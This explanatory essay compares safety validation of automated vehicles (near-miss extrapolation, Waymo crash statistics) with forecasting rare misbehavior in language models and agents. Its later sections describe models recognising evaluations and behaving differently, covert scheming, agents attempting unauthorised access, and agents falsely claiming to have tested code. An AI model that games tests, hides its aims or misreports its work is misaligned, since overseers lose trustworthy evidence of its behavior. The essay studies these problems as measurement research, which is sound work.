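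A disengagement rate depends on the safety driver as well as the vehicle. Suppose two companies test identical vehicles on the same roads. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 100 times in 100,000 miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over 10 times over the same distance. The second company appears ten times safer, although its vehicles are no better and its testing is probably more dangerous. If the public treats the rate as a safety score, companies have a reason to discourage takeovers and to test on easier roads, which also lowers the rate.

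When a safety driver takes over, engineers also can't observe what would have happened otherwise. They can replay the moment in a simulator and let the vehicle continue, to separate dangerous disengagements from cautious ones, but the result depends on how the simulated traffic reacts. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody is left to take over, so the earlier disengagement rate can't be compared with anything measured afterwards.

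### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme value theory uses the severity of near misses as well as their number. Civil engineers were the first to apply this branch of statistics, to work out what a structure must withstand over many years. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of a town that has 10 years of sea-level records and needs a wall for the next 100. The highest recorded levels follow a pattern, which engineers extend to levels that nobody has seen. For a vehicle, the Brake Threat Number can take the place of the sea level, and a value of 1 corresponds to the top of the wall.

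In the version best suited to continuous driving data, testers choose a threshold *u* and fit a curve only to the events above it. The rate of events above a higher level *x* is then

**rate above x = rate above u × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

The scale σ describes how far events typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the most severe ones become rarer. When ξ is 0, the second factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

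Small changes in the shape can matter a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle exceeds a Brake Threat Number of 0.5 once every 1,000 kilometers and σ is 0.05.

| Shape ξ | Chance that an event above 0.5 reaches 1 | Distance between such events |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | Never happens |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 22 million km |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million km |

After 250,000 kilometers, testers would have about 250 events above the threshold, enough to estimate ξ to within about 0.12. If their best estimate were 0, they could not rule out the values of ξ in the other two rows. A lower threshold would give more events, but more of these would be ordinary braking, which may follow a different pattern.

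Songchitruksa's dissertation *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, supervised by Tarko at Purdue University, applied the theory to right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. He recorded eight hours of traffic at each of several intersections and measured post-encroachment times by hand, because automatic image processing wasn't accurate enough. A time of zero or less counted as a collision. The estimates showed a promising relationship with past crash counts but were very uncertain. In a simulation, a few weeks of observation matched the precision of three years of crash counts, though that precision is modest. If an intersection had nine crashes in three years, the margin of error on its crash rate would still be about 65%.

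In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson estimated collision frequency from 250,000 kilometers of human driving. Their estimates were reasonable compared with statistics on rear-end crashes. But when they set the threshold so that the curve was fitted to only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. The researchers attribute this to the drivers being trained test drivers. That may well be right, but statistics about average drivers can't confirm it.

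The choice of severity measure also affected the results. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared a measure of closeness to the collision itself with one of closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, and found the second more robust. Åsljung found that the choice mattered less in subset simulation, the staged search described earlier, where all the measures he tried gave estimates fairly close to the true failure rate. Subset simulation mainly needs to rank cases correctly, whereas extreme value theory depends on the actual values, because they determine the shape of the curve.

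The road data in these studies all come from human drivers, and Åsljung's data cover only rear-end collisions. In 2017, Åsljung wrote that the method still needed validation on automated vehicles. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) applies the Brake Threat Number to field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. These intervals reflect the limited data, but the extrapolation assumes that crashes are more severe versions of the recorded near misses. That assumption may not hold for a vehicle that sometimes fails to detect a stopped truck, because it could hit one without a prior pattern of increasingly hard stops.

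Estimating crash rates from near misses can be useful even if the estimates are rough. Åsljung proposes monitoring near misses across a fleet after release and stopping the vehicles if the extrapolated crash rate is too high. In simulation, this significantly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe system, compared with waiting for crashes.

### The riskiest of 90,000 queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, applies extreme value theory to language models. It measures how close a query comes to causing a failure by its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. A harmless response to a query with an elicitation probability of 1% is a near miss, and the probability that it would have been a failure is already known. For near misses in driving, researchers have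 to infer that probability from other data.

The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small evaluation set.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to find the probability expected for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

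Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. If these scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a third, with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (1 in 460) for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1 in 60) for the riskiest of 100,000. If the tester had measured half the probability for the riskiest 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 160 instead of 1 in 60.

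The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory allows three kinds of tail, and Jones and colleagues chose the one with ξ = 0 for their scores. They justify this choice by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, and by checking the forecasts.

The main check used 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each query, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations of evaluation and deployment size they tested, 72% of forecasts were that close.

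The average error across all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so most errors were on the cautious side.

Fitting only the tail was still much more accurate than fitting a curve to all the queries. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given risk were off by a factor of about 6 on average with the tail method, and about 4,500 with the curve fitted to the whole set. The recorded cut-ins present the same difficulty, because the harmless cases largely determine a curve that testers need for the dangerous ones.

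Counting only one specific sentence as a failure is narrow, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses and checked them for a keyword indicating useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, although they extended to 10,000 queries at most. In some cases, no query in the evaluation set worked more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

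The experiment closest to agent misbehavior used 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a medical or sales assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the evaluation set had made the bad option the more likely choice. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two written options might not reflect what it does in open-ended use.

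These are early results on Claude 3 and 3.5 models from 2024. Angell and colleagues tested a related calculation on other models in their 2026 forecasts for reworded requests, described in the previous section. Both studies covered only text responses, not long tasks with tools. Jones and colleagues also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, while a developer who extrapolates from 1,000 queries to a billion has to forecast six.

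### What would an agent's near miss be?

Whether an agent's blocked action is a near miss, comparable to a near-crash, depends on which failures evaluators count. Suppose an agent tries to delete a database and a permission check stops it. This is a near miss for completed harm, but if evaluators count misbehavior and define it to include attempts to exceed authorization, the agent has already failed.

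In UK AISI's cyber tests, 122 runs produced 19 unsanctioned actions, none of which caused real-world harm as far as the institute could tell. If these had been independent near misses, the upper 95% bound on the chance that such an action causes harm would still be 15%. But the actions came from only 10 runs, and counting each of those runs as one near miss raises the bound to 26%. Even that bound is too low, because the runs influenced one another. Whether harm occurred also depended on people outside the test, such as the maintainer who refused the malicious code.

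Counts of blocked actions have much the same problem as counts of disengagements, because they depend on whatever does the blocking. An agent will be blocked more often if its developer tightens its permissions, even though it has not become more dangerous. Loosening the permissions lowers the count, but some of the actions that would have been blocked may now cause harm. Comparing two agents fairly would require giving them the same tasks, tools and permissions.

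The ratio of crashes to near misses need not stay the same from one system to the next. Suppose an older AI agent makes 100 forbidden attempts per million tasks and one in 1,000 gets past the controls, which is 0.1 harmful actions per million tasks. A more capable agent makes only 20 attempts per million tasks, but one in 50 gets through, so it causes 0.4 harmful actions per million tasks, four times as many. Greater skill could well change both numbers like this, since an agent that understands its environment better may waste fewer attempts on controls that work.

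Abandoned plans are even harder to interpret. An agent might write in its reasoning that it could use a colleague's password, then decide to ask for permission instead. That could mean it came close to misbehaving, or that it recognized a forbidden option and reliably rejects such options. Developers could also reduce the number of abandoned plans on record by training the model not to write down such thoughts, without changing what it does.

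Some harm occurs without either kind of near miss. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may delete it with valid permissions and without considering that anything is wrong. A count of last-moment corrections would miss this case, as it would miss the drivers who never reacted.

Measuring an elicitation probability at a chosen decision point would avoid part of this problem, because the result doesn't depend on whether the agent wrote down a plan or whether a control happened to work. Testers could stop an agent where it lacks a permission, sample its next action many times, and record how often it tries to get around the restriction. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest elicitation probability as a live warning during deployment, and to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. For an agent, that would warn about the next action, but the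 harm may depend on many later actions.

To find out whether any of these measures predicts completed harm, a developer could begin with minor harm that happens often enough to count, such as unwanted changes to a user's files. The monitoring log would have to record all tasks, near misses and completed cases, using the same definitions throughout. If there were one completed case for every 50 near misses, the developer would need about 4,800 near misses to estimate that ratio to within 20%. Repeating the count for several models and kinds of task would show whether the ratio is stable. If it varied between models even for unwanted file changes, the developer would have little reason to trust it for more serious harm, such as deleted databases.

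## Whether test results predict behavior on the road and in deployment

Testers use near-miss counts, scenario scores and importance-sampled crash rates to predict what a system will do after release. A test has predictive validity if its results forecast the rates later measured in use. At a minimum, systems that score better should fail less often after release. If the test produces a rate, that rate should also be close to the one observed later. Checking either requires test results from before release and reliable counts of failures after it. Such counts now exist for automated vehicles, mostly from one company.

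### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Quartz reported a 94% reduction for the previous update, which covered more than 220 million miles through March.

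The 95% figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had 3. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Crashes with any injury are more common. Waymo had 183, compared with an expected 1,024, a reduction of 82%. The table shows the most common types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
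|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideswipe or lane change | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

These counts include every crash, whoever caused it, and in most of the front-to-rear crashes the other driver probably hit Waymo's car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe rear-end crashes involving several companies' driverless vehicles. For every 100 crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one from behind, there were about 12 in which the automated vehicle hit the one ahead, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

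### Making the two sides comparable

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies that operate automated vehicles to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Until June 2025, this included trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police.

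Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 federal crash reports for Waymo in six months. Waymo estimates that about 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mile per hour. Police statistics omit many such minor collisions, so comparing them with all of Waymo's reports would make its cars look much worse than they are.

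Waymo's current figures use the methods of its peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, published in 2025. The study focused on injuries and airbag deployments, which are less likely to go unreported than minor damage. It also multiplied the human rate for injury crashes by 1/0.68, or about 1.5, to account for the 32% of these crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the current reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

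Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries. It uses the police report to determine whether a crash was serious, and marks the crash as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time. If three of the unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

Location matters too, because crashes are more frequent on dense city streets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2, the average human drivers would have if they did the same. Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each small area by the miles its vehicles drive there.

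The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, reached a similar result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human figures unchanged and removed minor crashes from the automated vehicles' reports. They read 736 reports from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about 159 of the crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

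The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes were reportable. If they had counted only the 25 clear cases, the reduction would have been 88%. But the federal data record police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable. Adding that share of Waymo's 308 rejected crashes to the count would lower the reduction to about 44%. Waymo does better than human drivers under either assumption.

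In two cities, the IIHS results are much less favorable to Waymo than its own. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 3% higher than human drivers', while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. But the IIHS figure rests on only two Waymo crashes. In San Francisco, they found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. With the underreporting correction, the IIHS human injury rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles would almost match Waymo's benchmarks. For San Francisco, the IIHS rate would be 1.9 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.7. Most of this gap is probably due to location, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer, but it makes the result sensitive to the weighting. If the right benchmark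 were half of 6.7, Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco's injury crashes would be 80%.

### Empty cars, old cars and deaths

Some critics object that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study is independent, although it also relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that the companies wrote. Waymo publishes the data behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures and minor incidents. Crash rates exclude incidents in which a robotaxi blocks a street without hitting anything.

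Another objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, when nobody inside can be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes overall involved an injury, but the share was 44% when someone was in the automated vehicle. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, its 82% reduction in those crashes would shrink to about 72%. This adjustment is rough because occupied cars may also drive at different times and on different routes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%.

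The human benchmark includes old cars and drunk or distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with newer cars addresses part of this problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo took part. Bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent than for the overall driving population and 90% less frequent than for the latest generation of vehicles. There is no similar benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

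Waymo's record also excludes freeways and significant snow. The human benchmark has the same limits, so the comparison is fair for the streets it covers but can't be extended to others. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix problems around construction sites.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 6 over the distance Waymo has driven. The Arizona Daily Star found one death in Waymo's federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car, which fled. If Waymo's total were two fatal crashes, its true rate could be from 4% to 120% of the human rate.

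### Did the scenario tests predict this record?

A good road record doesn't show that the tests before release were good, since a company could test badly and still build a safe car. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes several kinds of scenario test, including collision avoidance testing, which covers conflicts that somebody else starts, such as another driver running a red light. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that a simulator runs each scenario with Waymo's software and with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the conflict. Before launching driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. The software had to do at least as well as the model driver in each group on both collisions and serious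 injuries, and it passed.

This result can't be converted into a crash rate because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road. Kusano and colleagues say the program isn't meant to predict the number of collisions or serious injuries. They also limit the number of scenarios in which the model driver would easily avoid a crash or could never avoid one, since these don't help compare it with the software. Waymo uses other methods to assess conflicts the car might start and failures of its sensors.

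Waymo's road record matches the tests in some ways. For example, the scenarios include vehicles crossing the car's path, and Waymo has had far fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had. But the tests' collision count leaves out impacts that affect only the car's rear, and the simulator doesn't estimate the risk that a third vehicle will hit a car that has just braked. The tests could therefore have predicted little about front-to-rear crashes, the largest remaining category, which account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes.

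Data from supervised driving showed that Waymo's cars would rarely hit the vehicle ahead in driverless operation, but covered too few miles to estimate the rate of severe crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators behind the wheel. It includes only one case of Waymo's car hitting the vehicle ahead, and that collision happened in a simulation. Teoh and colleagues later found the same pattern in driverless operation. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times.

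Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results resemble the later 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but they are weak evidence that the simulations predicted it. Software that obeys the speed limit will avoid many crashes caused by speeding. The simulations also started from crashes that people had, so they couldn't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

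No published study appears to link an automated fleet's scenario scores to its later crash rate. Waymo's public data would make such a study difficult, because its tests assess one software release at a time while its crash record combines all of them. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a single release would have to drive about 140 million miles before researchers could estimate its crash rate to within 20%. If Waymo holds back any release that fails, researchers also have no failing release on the road for comparison. A university that admits only applicants with high exam scores has the same problem in testing whether the exam predicts grades.

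It can be unclear whether a better score means better driving. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor because it braked earlier and harder instead of passing close by. Kusano and colleagues considered the new behavior more cautious, and the release still met the criteria. They may well be right, but their view rests on their judgment of the driving, since the test score got worse.

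Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars is easier to study because many models have both track results and crash records. According to Waymo, the technology prevents about half of crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, so a car that stops in time on every track run may still hit other cars on the road. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2022 that emergency braking was associated with 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights. The institute's original track test took place in daylight, and passing it was a poor guide to what the system would do in the dark. The institute later added a night test.

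### Checking the simulator

A scenario test in a simulator can predict what happens on the road only if the simulated car behaves like the real one. Waymo records sensor data on a test track or a public road and uses it to run new versions of the software in simulation. Its engineers also add delays based on how long each part of the software takes in a real car, because the software could otherwise react faster in the simulator than it would on the road.

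Before each launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most scenarios, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at each moment. These criteria tolerate errors that make the software look worse than it is. That is sensible for a pass-or-fail decision, but a simulator that overstates collisions would give too high an estimate of the crash rate.

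The check covers only a small part of the test program. The track tests use soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies because the car might hit them, but 52% of the 13,000 scenarios involve other vehicles. Even if all 70 results matched and were independent, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still have a mismatch, at 95% confidence.

Across about 10 repeats of the whole evaluation with the same software, a group's collision score changed by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios in 95% of cases. A smaller difference between two releases could therefore be due to chance.

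Road testing can also reveal situations missing from the database. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each showing what might have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over. The database didn't cover 106 of them (25%), and nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo then added scenarios for the missing cases. Waymo would need to review a new batch of events to find out how much the larger database still misses.

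### When a system recognizes the test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same in a test as in the same situation in use. Volkswagen deliberately violated this assumption. In 2015 it admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected official emissions tests, which took place on rollers in a laboratory. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them at other times. Researchers from West Virginia University had measured exhaust on the road and found up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem, and the European Union later added tests on public roads.

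Volkswagen's engineers had to program the software to recognize tests. A language model might learn to do so without anyone intending it, because many tests look different from ordinary use. This ability is part of what researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- They showed a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use.
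- They checked whether the original model mentioned being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in its reasoning.
- They looked for other reasoning about how someone might monitor or grade it.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions being tested | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
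| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across the conventional tests, the copy classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it misclassified real conversations, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

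The first measure shows that a transcript contains enough clues to identify a test if someone asks. It doesn't show that the model noticed those clues while working or that they affected its behavior. The second measure comes closer to showing this, but it misses cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so in writing.

A test result could be badly wrong if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the tempting situations it thinks are real and 1% of those it thinks are tests. A conventional test that it recognizes 99% of the time would give a misbehavior rate of 1.1%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5% of the time, the rate would be 9.6%. Importance sampling couldn't correct this error, because the model itself behaves differently in the test. Deployment simulation would come close to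 9.6% if the model suspected a test in the same conversations as in real use.

Some evidence suggests that models do change their behavior when they recognize a test. Williams and colleagues used an automated monitor, which flagged awareness of testing as affecting GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not show why it acted. Experiments that change the awareness itself provide better evidence. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that awareness of being evaluated reduced covert misbehavior and that a lack of awareness increased it. Also in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing a test, and in some tests the model then misbehaved somewhat more.

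These experiments show that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behavior, but they don't provide a way to correct test results to predict behavior in deployment. Tests could also overstate risk, since a model that believes nothing is real might take risks it would otherwise avoid. GPT-5.2's low recognition rates in simulated chats may not hold for agents, because an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls has many more chances to notice that a file or server is fake.

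### Counting failures after release

A crash usually leaves damage that someone can inspect, and researchers could estimate how many crashes human drivers leave unreported by comparing police reports with insurance data and a national telephone survey. Users may not notice an AI agent's misbehavior. For example, a user may not discover for months, if ever, that a coding agent falsely claimed to have tested a program. If a developer used to catch 2% of such claims and a new monitor catches 20%, the recorded rate will rise tenfold even though the agent makes them as often as before.

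Agents also have no agreed human benchmark. Police statistics show how often people crash, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often employees claim to have done checks they skipped or use access they shouldn't have. A developer can still compare a new agent with an old one, as long as the tasks and the method of detecting such behavior stay the same.

Even in driving, where failures are easier to count than they are for AI agents, outsiders often can't calculate crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that American companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies don't.

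The AI incident-reporting rules in California and the EU also do not appear to require the number of tasks or conversations in which incidents occurred. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents.

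Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require knowing how far the vehicles drove. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. Researchers could compare types of AI incident in the same way, for example to see whether unauthorized access accounts for a larger share of one company's incidents than another's. They couldn't tell from this whether it happens more often per task.

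The method also depends on how companies describe their incidents. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the companies' accounts of crashes. In 26 cases, data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang attributes the errors to how the companies framed their accounts. Developers will probably write most reports about their own agents too, so a reader may need the record of commands and permissions to tell what an agent did.
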